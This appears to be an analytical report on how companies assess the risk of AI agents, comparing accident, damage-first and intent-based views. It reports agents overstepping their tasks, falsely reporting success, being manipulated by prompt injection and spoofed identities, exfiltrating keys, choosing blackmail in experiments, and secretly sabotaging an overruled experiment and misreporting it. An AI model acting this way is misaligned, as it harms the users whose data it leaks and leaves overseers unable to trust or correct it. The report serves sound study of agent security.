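The analyst's list of commands also has to be manageable. The analyst can usefully ask the four questions about a command like "delete volume", but many coding and maintenance agents can run any command on a server, so the analyst would have to ask the same four questions about everything the server can do.

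Conventional risk management expects an assessor to review each activity before it starts, with its full scope set out, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Reid and colleagues call this a bottleneck and report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise or guarantee. They consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and start-ups but give no figure for how often this happens, so the claim is best read as an informed description of current practice.

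Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits the existing assessment. This works for narrow, repetitive jobs but rules out the flexible ones that make agents attractive. Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The agent could submit each plan for approval, or the company could treat it like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence of good work builds up. They add that the comparison is imperfect, since nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable.

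Continuous monitoring is another possible answer. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can keep exactly the permissions it was given and still become unsafe as its behaviour drifts. They propose allowing an action $x$ only when

$$S(x) \ge U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon$$

$S(x)$ uses what the system can observe to estimate the agent's capacity to act correctly. $U(x)$ estimates the risk from changes in the agent's behaviour, and $SB(x)$ the risk from unequal treatment of different groups. $RG(x)$ covers actions that look harmless individually but not in sequence, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is a safety margin.

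This could catch an unfamiliar failure that showed up as a change in behaviour or a suspicious sequence. If the failure showed up as neither, all three risk terms could stay low and the rule would allow the action. Marín and Chaudhary chose the terms to cover documented failures and don't claim that the list is complete. They say deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, might need its own term. They have not yet tested the system empirically, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would raise.

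### Two weeks of "Agents of Chaos"

Testers can look for unlisted failures by giving agents real tools and letting people interact with the agents freely. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this with six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and between them they had email accounts, persistent memory, Discord access and the ability to run system commands. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

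The team wrote up eleven case studies, nearly all of them failures. Some were plainly attacks. One researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner, opened a new private channel, and got the agent to agree to delete its own memory and configuration files. Another persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" he could edit from outside, then used it to make the agent remove people from the server.

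Other failures began with requests that contained no trick. A researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file that each check would alter. The agent set up two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. In a later test, the same agent and another were instructed to reply to each other's messages, and their exchange continued for at least nine days. Nobody had asked for an endless conversation, although it used only about 60,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which is cheap.

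The agents also resisted many attacks, including hidden instructions in images, encoded text and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. The agent that was fooled by the borrowed display name in a new channel had detected the same trick in the original channel.

The study can't show what share of failures in ordinary use would be accidents, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen and did not estimate their rates. But several of the cases fit STPA well, especially those in which an agent reported success and the system's state contradicted the report. A supervisor who relies on such reports has a false picture of the system and may give the next command based on it. For the storage agent, confirmation of a backup or a deletion should therefore come from the cloud service and never from the agent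 alone.

### An agent is not a faulty valve

The first of the eleven cases also raises the main objection to the accident view. A researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it looked for other methods and proposed resetting the whole mail account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. The agent then wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server.

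A faulty valve doesn't look for another pipe. Engineers often assume that barriers fail independently, so that two barriers which each fail once in 100 demands will both fail about once in 10,000. The assumption is unsafe for an agent that treats a refusal as a problem to solve. Suppose there are ten other ways to reach a forbidden result, and each has a 5% chance of having been left open. A random fault that happened to take one of those routes would get through 5% of the time. An agent that tried all ten would succeed with probability

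$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The ten routes are invented for illustration, but the early version of Claude Opus 5 that tried to get around a network restriction was looking for a route in the same way, without being asked to.

Safety engineers have a good reply to part of this. Leveson designed STPA for systems with pilots, operators and software that make decisions, and people at work often get around obstacles, as when a nurse silences an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. An analyst can treat the agent as this kind of decision-maker and, for each command it lacks, ask which other commands would have the same effect. For the mail agent, this would probably have identified the account reset, since the agent could run system commands and change its own setup.

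But the analyst can't pursue every combination of commands and must decide which ones the agent is likely to try, based on what it is trying to achieve and what it has been told to avoid. The mail agent was trying to keep a secret, and its instructions apparently gave too little weight to keeping its owner's mailbox working. An assessor could record that explanation under either classification of the reset. It would be a side effect, and therefore unintentional, under Siva Kumar and colleagues' categories, but a matter of agent intent under Forrester's definition, since the agent came up with it as a means to its objective.

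The difference between a valve and an agent matters more when the company changes the model. A more capable model may find routes that its predecessor missed, even with the same permissions and instructions, though it may also be better at recognising when to stop. A year without accidents under the old model is therefore weak evidence about the new one, which makes the likelihood score the least reliable part of an accident-based assessment.

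## The view that possible damage matters more than intent

An assessor can find out how much harm an agent could do, and reduce that amount, even when nobody can estimate how likely the harm is. Supporters of this view rate an agent by what it can reach and which actions it can complete there. They give it the same rating whether they expect the harm to come from an attacker, a mistake or the agent's own choice.

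One argument for this view is that assessors can verify permissions but not motives. A permission is a setting in a system the company controls, so an assessor can read it, then make a forbidden request and check that it fails. No comparable test exists for a motive. An assessor can ask the agent why it did something, but the answer comes from the same model, so it isn't independent evidence.

Another argument is that a limit on damage also works against causes nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the causes of harm into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. An agent can't leak an access key that never enters its working environment, whichever of these is the cause.

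In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the employee ran it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud access keys and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The researcher was playing an attacker, but the employee meant well and the agent was following its user's instructions, so an assessment of the agent's motives would probably have found nothing wrong. Blocking unapproved outgoing traffic or keeping the file out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft.

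### Clinton's four questions

Anthropic's deputy CISO, Jason Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, published the four questions that his team asks about a proposed agent:

1. **What untrusted content does it take in?** This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email, web pages and public code.
2. **What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?** Reading is less of a concern than writing, and the ability to run code or contact outside systems adds to the risk. The assessor also needs to know whose identity the agent uses.
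3. **What is the blast radius if it is misaligned?** Clinton's quick calculation is scope times severity. The scope might be one file or the whole organisation, and the severity might range from an oddity in the records to a serious incident.
4. **What can the company observe?** Staff should be able to tell the agent's actions from the user's, and the records should reach the system where the security team already investigates problems.

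The answers describe the risk, and the principle of least agency then guides the decision. Anthropic usually gives an agent to a small group, watches the telemetry and then widens access. Clinton doesn't consider refusal the safe option, because employees who can't get approval tend to connect agents anyway, which leaves the security team with no telemetry and usually no way to switch the agents off.

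The first question comes from threat modelling, but the third applies equally to a hostile person and a misaligned agent. None of the four questions is about how likely the agent is to misbehave or what it is trying to do, although Clinton elsewhere compares a misaligned agent to an insider attack.

Clinton adds that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is near zero and the company should move quickly. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but it understates the risk of accidents such as the storage agent's deletion of payroll data.

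### The incident-response agent

Clinton's main example is an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers when a production service fails. Someone has to open a chat channel, bring in the right colleagues and keep a record, often in the middle of the night. The agent had three tools for this work, which let it read production logs, use Slack to open the channel and run the process, and draft a review of the incident afterwards.

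The team answered its four questions as follows:

| Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None. The agent read only Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack, so an injection would need an insider or a compromised account |
| Actions | It could read widely but write only new documents and Slack messages. It could not edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside systems |
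| Blast radius | At worst, some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a channel with restricted access |
| Observability | Every action went to the central security log, so anything unexpected would come to light within minutes |

Anthropic accepted this risk. In November 2025 it moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident immediately afterwards, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace, a record of the functions a program was running when it failed. Its assigned work was done, and the engineer on call had not arrived. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered for the first time whether it could fix the problem itself.

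The agent couldn't change code, so it messaged another agent on Slack that could and asked for a fix. The second agent wrote one and submitted it for review, and a person checked the change before putting it into production. Staff later reconstructed this from the logs. Clinton says the worst possible result was an uploaded code change that contained a line from the production logs. Anthropic has since made such exchanges between agents a regular part of its incident work, and people monitor them.

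Clinton concludes that companies should limit what agents can access and do, rather than rely on what they believe today's model is unable to do. The case supports this conclusion, because a person had to review the code change whichever agent had suggested it, so the safeguard worked even for a step nobody had planned. A rating based on how Opus 4 behaved would have been out of date on the day of the upgrade.

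But the team's rating understated what the agent could do. A seemingly harmless Slack message from it set another agent to work on the company's code. If the code-writing agent was already on Slack during the assessment, the team missed a way for the first agent to affect the code. If it joined later, the first agent gained that ability without any change to its permissions. An assessor therefore has to know what the recipients of an agent's messages can do, and check again when new recipients appear.

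The agent also exceeded its task without reading anything the team considered untrusted. A company that stopped at the first question because it had heard that the risk was near zero would not have looked at the agent's access to Slack. An assessor should check what the production logs contain before accepting the answer "none", because these logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the web addresses they request.

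### Reachable surface and completed effect

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders published in August, offers more precise terms for what Clinton's second and third questions cover:

- The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The *effective blast radius* is the blast radius with the company's controls in force.
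- The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result the agent can bring about on its own, before a person or a separate control has to decide whether it may go further.

Anthropic's incident-response agent could reach the company's code through the second agent. The most it could do by that route was propose a change, because a person still had to decide whether to use it.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send, but by then it has already read the records and might disclose them by another permitted route. Disclosure is also irreversible. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data an agent can read and the effects it can have outside the company.

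The maximum completed effect also depends on how often the agent can repeat an action. Suppose the invoice agent can pay up to $5,000 per payment without approval, and a clerk reviews its payments once a day. If the agent can make 300 payments between reviews, it could lose $1.5 million, so an assessor who recorded $5,000 as the maximum loss would be wrong. A daily limit of $50,000 on total payments would reduce the maximum to $50,000, whether the cause was a forged invoice or a misunderstanding.

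Working out what an agent can reach can be difficult even when every setting is correct. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent then used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it correctly found the destination on the approved list. Anthropic now describes approving an address as granting access to every function available there. Permissions are easier to verify than motives, but an assessor has to check what each permission allows in practice.

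### The invoice agent that renews a subscription

OpenAI also describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription before it lapses, so that invoice processing can continue. The company using the agent may permit payments to this supplier, and the amount may be within the agent's limit. But renewing means entering into a contract, which has legal consequences, and OpenAI considers renewal outside the agent's authorised task.

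An employee in the same position would recognise that renewing is a new commitment and refer it to someone authorised to make it. Conventional software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and try to pay.

Assessing this example requires knowing the purpose of the task as well as the agent's permissions. An assessor who looked only at what the agent can access would see an ordinary payment to an approved supplier. The payment is wrong because the company asked the agent to process invoices and did not ask it to make contracts. OpenAI likewise says that the key distinction is whether the renewal is part of the task.

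The organisation's purpose determines whether the renewal is in scope. It would be out of scope whether the agent was trying to be helpful, had misread a reminder or was following a planted instruction, so supporters of the damage-first view can accept the example without rating the agent's intent. They can also enforce that purpose through permissions, for instance by having the payment system reject any payment that doesn't match an existing purchase order.

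That works if someone thinks of it in time. Nobody can list every action that might seem to support invoice processing, and a company that anticipated renewals might not anticipate the agent accepting a supplier's new terms to get an invoice released. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. To set those limits, someone has to compare the agent's objective and constraints with the actions it might choose, which is close to what Forrester calls agent intent.

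Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, so they benefit when customers decide they can use agents safely. Clinton says the four questions are meant to find the conditions for approving an agent rather than to reach a verdict, and he illustrates the controls with features of Claude Cowork. Rating agents by reach also gives much of the work to the customer, who sets the permissions, and draws attention away from how often the seller's model misbehaves.

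However, government agencies that don't sell agents give similar advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other countries' agencies, describes agents in its introduction as able to automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. CyberScoop quotes the guide's advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritize resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

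### Three scoring schemes

A company with fifty agents also needs a consistent way to decide which ones need the most attention. Three published schemes turn questions like Clinton's into ratings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* describes a scheme from the Responsible AI Institute (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026). *AURA* describes a University of Exeter scheme that rates individual actions and can run while an agent is working (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025).

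| Scheme | Inputs | Rule for combining them | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | The agent's components, design and capabilities, which point to entries in a register of risks; impact and likelihood for each risk, from 1 to 5 | A risk needs specific controls if it meets the company's thresholds for both impact and likelihood | Two hypothetical examples; no empirical evaluation |
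| TrustX ARC | Twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity, from 1 to 3; the agent's level of autonomy, from 1 to 5 | A single score of 3, or the top level of autonomy, makes the agent high-risk | Illustrative scores for seven types of agent |
| AURA | Scores from 0 to 1 for an action on each dimension, in each context where it applies; a weight for each | A weighted average, scaled to run from 0 to 100 | One sample case |

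None of the three papers reports a test of whether agents with higher ratings later cause more harm, or whether two assessors would give the same agent the same rating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their scales differently. For now, the schemes are best used as checklists with rules attached.

None of them scores intent as a separate dimension, though some of them touch on it. AURA's sample record of an action has an "intent" field that gives the action's purpose, in this case signing up for an account. The register that Khoo and colleagues drafted includes an agent that deliberately delegates tasks to get around controls.

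The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. If $s_d$ is an action's score on dimension $d$, averaged over the contexts, and $u_d$ is the weight of that dimension, the AURA score is

$$\gamma = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d u_d s_d}{\sum_d u_d}$$

Suppose the storage agent is about to delete the only copy of a volume. An assessor gives the action 0.1 for consent, autonomy, privacy and cascading impact, and 1.0 for reversibility because nobody could undo it. With equal weights, the result is

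$$100 \times \frac{0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0}{5} = 28$$

Under the sample thresholds that Satta Chiris and Mishra give, any action scoring below 30 would be approved automatically, so a permanent deletion would go ahead despite the worst possible score for reversibility. Adding more dimensions makes the assessment look more thorough but worsens this problem, because a single high score then has less effect on the average. With eleven scores of 0.1 and one of 1.0, the average falls to 17.5.

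Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. Their optional concentration measure is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores, which gives the deletion 72 out of 100. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the spread is high. The safeguard works only if the company acts on both numbers, and a company that uses only the sample thresholds would miss the warning.

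TrustX ARC prevents the problem by using what Liu and colleagues call the "critical dimension" rule, under which one score of 3 is enough to make an agent high-risk. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 averages 14/12, or about 1.17, well below the 1.5 that divides low from medium risk. It would take three scores of 3 to raise the average to 1.5. In the paper's example, a system that advises on decisions averages only 1.42 but receives the top rating because it handles regulated data.

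Under the rules as written, the highest score alone determines an agent's risk level, so the average never changes the result. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, in which case the average is also 1. If the highest score is 2, the agent is medium-risk, and if it is 3, the agent is high-risk. Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps separate low from medium risk, but the highest score already separates them.

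Relying on the highest score also makes the ratings coarse. Of the seven types of agent in the paper, four were rated high-risk, three medium and none low. An agent with one score of 3 gets the same rating as an agent with eight scores of 3, so a CISO with thirty high-risk agents would need another way to decide which to deal with first.

The rule also cannot correct a wrong score. Liu and colleagues rate a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, as medium-risk with an average score of 1.25. They give it 1 for action authority, but their scale reserves 1 for agents that only read or advise and gives 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. An agent with that authority should be high-risk under their scheme.

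The Singapore framework's thresholds can exclude a severe risk, even though the framework doesn't average risks either. Khoo and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical research assistant that starts with 38 relevant risks. The company in the example keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves ten risks and 17 controls. These thresholds exclude a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, but keep one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. The ten risks don't include the register's entry for a model whose learned objectives differ from the organisation's. A company could retain the worst cases by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

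### Two agents with the same permissions

Critics of the damage-first view object that it treats two agents with the same permissions as equally risky, even if one is much more likely to exceed its task. Anthropic's incident-response agent had the same permissions before and after its upgrade, so both versions would have received the same rating. However, only the upgraded version asked for a code change that nobody had requested.

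Two agents that can do the same damage in a single incident can still cause very different total losses. Suppose each could lose the company $20,000 before anyone intervened. Over 10,000 tasks, one does so once and the other 100 times. The first costs the company $20,000 and the second $2 million.

The best reply is that a company should set its limits as if the agent will reach them. In this example, the company could stop either agent after the first $20,000 loss and require a person to restart it. The more error-prone agent would then stop more often, which is a good reason to choose the other one, but it could not lose $2 million unnoticed. Measurements of behaviour would still help the company choose a model and decide how many reviewers it needs, but they would not justify wider permissions, because a model's tendencies can change with an upgrade while a limit outside the model stays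 in place. Clinton similarly advises companies to design for the models they will have in six months.

This reply is convincing when a tight limit still leaves the agent able to do its job, but weaker when the job requires dangerous access. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. By Anthropic's account, the possible damage grows with capability and access. The company accepts this because failures have become less likely and going without agents now means giving up more, so its decision depends partly on how the model tends to behave.

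The possible damage also depends on the model. Anthropic judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release in April 2026, considering the model's capabilities as well as its permissions. It also reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around unwritten restrictions. Two agents with the same permissions may therefore differ in how much harm they could do as well as in how often they would do it.

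## The view that intent should be a risk dimension of its own

A list of permissions would not have shown that Anthropic's upgraded incident-response agent was about to start asking for code changes. Some analysts want risk assessments to cover that kind of change in behavior. Forrester analyst Jeff Pollard made the case in an August 2026 post, *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security*.

Pollard starts with how security teams investigate. When something went wrong, they used to trace the actions back to a user, because a person had decided on each action and the software had only carried it out. With an agent, the user specifies a result and the agent chooses the steps. Tracing the actions back may therefore lead to someone who asked for nothing improper, and the investigator still has to find out whether the agent should have taken those steps.

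### Forrester's definition and where it came from

Forrester defines an agent's intent as the relationship between its objective, its constraints and the path of actions it selects. The objective alone doesn't establish intent, which is why Pollard insists that "a prompt is not intent". A single action doesn't either, because the definition refers to a path. An assessor also needs the constraints to tell a resourceful agent from one that broke a rule. Pollard applies the definition to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which he interprets as OpenAI's agents trying to satisfy a test objective, not to hack a company.

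The definition is an addition to an older scheme. In 2025 Forrester launched AEGIS (Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails for Information Security), which divides a CISO's work on agents into six domains:

- governance, risk and compliance
- identity and access management
- data security and privacy
- application security
- threat management
- zero-trust architecture, in which systems check every request, including those from inside the network

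Forrester's *Introducing AEGIS* already told CISOs to secure intent as well as infrastructure. Some of the controls listed in TechTarget's *How the AEGIS framework mitigates agentic AI risks* depend on knowing an agent's purpose, such as limiting data access to a stated purpose and constraining the agent's objectives. Others, such as short-lived permissions and detailed logs, are compatible with any of the four views. A company could adopt most of AEGIS without rating an agent's intent.

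The 2026 post adds a distinction between task adherence and goal adherence. Presumably, an agent adheres to its task if it delivers what the user asked for, and to its goal if the result also serves the purpose behind the request. Pollard also sorts the results of a divergence into useful emergent behaviour, engineered benefit (the agent works as designed), accidental harm and purposeful harm.

Forrester sells the full report only to its clients, so outsiders can judge the idea from the public post but can't check whether the method works. The post doesn't define the two kinds of adherence, give a test for separating accidental from purposeful harm, or include a rating scale. It also offers no evidence that two assessors would classify the same event the same way.

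### A recruitment agent, layer by layer

Pollard divides intent into five layers, any of which can diverge from the others. Suppose a company uses an agent to shortlist job applicants. A recruiter asks it for a list, by Friday, of ten who are likely to stay at least two years. The agent delivers ten names on Thursday. Its log shows that it searched the human resources drive and opened 140 personnel files, including sick-leave records, to work out what kind of employee stays. It then ranked the applicants by how closely they matched that profile. It could open the files because the company had given it the same access as the human resources staff.

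| Layer | What the assessor asks | What the assessor records | Does the agent's path fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | What did the developer design the agent to do? | Rank applicants from their applications and interview notes | No, it used records the developer never planned for |
| Organisation | Why did the company deploy it? | To fill vacancies faster, within its privacy and equal-treatment policies | Faster, but outside the policies |
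| Role | What may this user or function request? | Shortlists drawn from applications; only managers may consult personnel files | No |
| User | What is the person trying to accomplish? | Ten applicants likely to stay two years, by Friday | Yes |
| Agent | Which path did the agent select? | Search the drive, open 140 files, infer who stays, rank the applicants | |

The agent followed its task but not the company's goal, so a dashboard that counted shortlists delivered on time would show a success. The layers also help locate the fault. If the recruiter had asked for the sick-leave records, the first divergence would be between the user and the role, and the remedy would be to talk to the recruiter. Here the recruiter's request was proper, but the agent chose improper means to fulfil it.

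Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026) had proposed a similar scheme at Microsoft five months earlier, in *Governing AI Agent Behavior*. It has four layers, none of which covers the agent's own path. Unlike Pollard's post, it ranks the layers, with organisational intent first, then role, developer and user intent. The recruiter's wish for a reliable prediction therefore could not justify breaking the privacy policy, however the recruiter worded the request.

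Before approval, an assessor can complete only four of the five rows. The fifth, the agent's path, doesn't exist until the agent has run, so the assessor has to forecast it from tests or a trial. The four outcomes are also hard to use in advance. The request made by Anthropic's incident-response agent would probably count as useful emergent behaviour because it led to a working repair, but the same request would have been harmful if the repair had been faulty. And it isn't clear whether the recruitment agent caused accidental or purposeful harm, since it opened the files deliberately but nobody meant to harm the employees.

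For this agent, the role row was enough, as a supporter of the damage-first view would point out. It showed that a shortlisting agent did not need personnel files, so the company could have removed the access before the first run. But if the same agent also arranged transfers for existing staff, it would need their files for that work. Opening a file would then be correct for one task and wrong for another, even with the same account, folder and command. Only a comparison with the purpose of the current task can distinguish the two cases. A person or software could make that comparison, or it could be built into a permission that expires with the task.

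### Access by declared purpose, and "intent drift"

Copty and colleagues recommend writing down each layer of intent and granting an agent only the access that its documented purpose needs. *AI agent intent, explained*, from Silverfort, which sells identity-security software, describes one way for software to check an agent's access against its purpose. The software summarises the builder's instructions as a "declared intent", then compares that summary with the agent's tools and permissions, and later with each action the agent takes. If an agent meant to answer questions about order status could also write to the billing database, the software would flag the mismatch before the agent had done anything. If the agent tried to write to the database, the software could block the action or ask a person to approve it.

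Silverfort says the software doesn't need to know whether a hidden instruction, a configuration change or something else caused the deviation. That makes the method practical, but it also means the method checks scope without revealing what the agent is aiming at. In Forrester's terms, declared intent belongs mainly to the maker's layer. Silverfort acknowledges that nobody has verified the declaration, which may be vague or wrong. For example, "Help the human resources team with hiring" could be read as covering the 140 personnel files.

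Few companies use intent-based access control yet. Silverfort reports that the research firm Gartner rates it as "embryonic", with a market penetration below 1%. The first obstacle Gartner lists is confusion over whose intent the system should apply.

Much of the support for this view comes from companies with products to sell. Proofpoint's *The Agent Integrity Framework* (2026) promises a way to "continuously verify intent", and Lasso Security's *Securing Agentic AI* argues that most existing tools cannot determine whether an agent should take a specific action at a given moment. Silverfort claims that a deviation from declared purpose is itself a signal worth acting on. This is plausible, but its article gives no figures for how many deviations are harmless. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since it sells research and advice on the subject.

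In an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, Dhivya Balasubramanian uses "intent drift" to describe a security control that remains in place after the reason for it no longer applies, though the term may suggest an agent whose aims gradually change. Her example is the 2022 breach at Uber. An attacker with a contractor's stolen credentials repeatedly sent login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor approved one. The control worked as its designers intended, but their assumption that people would reject false requests no longer held.

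Balasubramanian proposes three questions to ask before automating a control: why it exists, whether that reason still applies, and what changes when an automated system runs it at scale. These questions are useful for the recruitment agent. The company may have opened the drive to all human resources staff because they knew the confidentiality rules and would look at only a few files a week. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that can open 140 files in a minute, yet the agent inherits the same access. Other writers use "intent drift" to describe a system's behaviour. Rapid7, a security company, applies the term to machine-learning jobs that unexpectedly read stored secrets or internal systems. A CISO who sees it in a product description should therefore ask which meaning the seller intends.

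### The agent as an insider

Security teams already have a discipline for dealing with people who do harm with access they legitimately hold. Clinton claims that an agent that drifts out of alignment with a company's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". This is close to true from the outside, since both use valid credentials on systems they are allowed to enter, and a firewall has no basis for blocking either. But this is a problem for the intent view, because if nobody can tell the two apart while they are happening, the first response can't depend on knowing which one it is.

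Clinton is concerned about speed, and he cites an average of 67 days for organisations to contain an insider incident. The figure comes from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which studied 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident. The average was 81 days a year earlier, and organisations contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study. The figure covers human insiders and thieves using their credentials, so it is a warning about slow procedures but does not measure how long a company would take to stop an agent.

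Insider-risk programmes usually separate malicious, negligent and compromised staff. In the Ponemon study, negligence caused 53% of incidents, malicious insiders 27% and credential theft 20%. IBM's *What are insider threats?* classes people who bypass security controls to save time as negligent, and that description fits the recruitment agent reasonably well. An agent controlled by an injected instruction would count as compromised.

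In the study, a negligent incident cost an average of $747,107 and a malicious one $742,125, a difference of less than 1%. For human insiders, at least in this sample, knowing the motive would barely have helped an assessor estimate the size of the loss. The motive would have been more useful for choosing a remedy, because training helps a careless employee but does little to stop a thief.

Official definitions in the United States don't require malice either. They cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. The definitions do require authorised access and damaging action, and an agent can meet both conditions. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models for their tendency to misuse access, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if testing and monitoring fail. *I'm Sorry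 Dave* (2025) also supports borrowing methods from personnel security, despite "profound differences" in how people and AI systems work.

The comparison can also be an argument against rating intent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls an agent an "agentic insider threat" if it acts against human wishes because of a subtly wrong goal it acquired in training. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from the definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation, but a good intent score at approval would still be worthless for those agents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case that avoids the problem by assuming that the AI is misaligned. Assessors then have to judge whether monitoring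 and other controls would catch what it did.

### From the 2025 blackmail experiment to the tests of 2026

The best-known evidence that agents can choose harmful means comes from an Anthropic experiment on what it called agentic misalignment. Nolan (2025) reported the results for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Anthropic placed each model in a fictional company and let it read the internal email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. By design, the model could realistically only accept replacement or threaten to expose the engineer.

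Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to The Decoder, these rates came from a text-only version of the test. Anthropic stressed that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers other options. The experiment showed that models could choose a harmful act without an attacker asking for one, but it provided no estimate of how often they would do so in an office.

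Those models are now old, and Anthropic has since explained much of the behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as fictional AIs tend to. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

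The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original blackmail evaluation. A zero can be misleading, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A company that used the blackmail score to rate intent would have judged Sonnet 4.5 too favorably.

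Newer tests use more varied and less theatrical situations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 35 workplace scenarios across seven industries and ran each one 25 times on ten models. The agent has a routine job, an inbox and simulated tools. While working it comes across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity to respond improperly, for example by deceiving someone or getting round a control. Zhang and colleagues then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. These are the shares of responses that an AI judge classed as misaligned, for six of the models:

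| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The judge agreed substantially with a human expert on a sample of 105 responses, though it sometimes labeled neutral phrases as malicious. Those errors could explain some of the smallest figures, but not a gap of 62 percentage points.

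*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures in a smaller number of elaborate simulations. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead has overruled the objection. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key input with zeros, let the job finish, and reported a normal success. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked direct questions.

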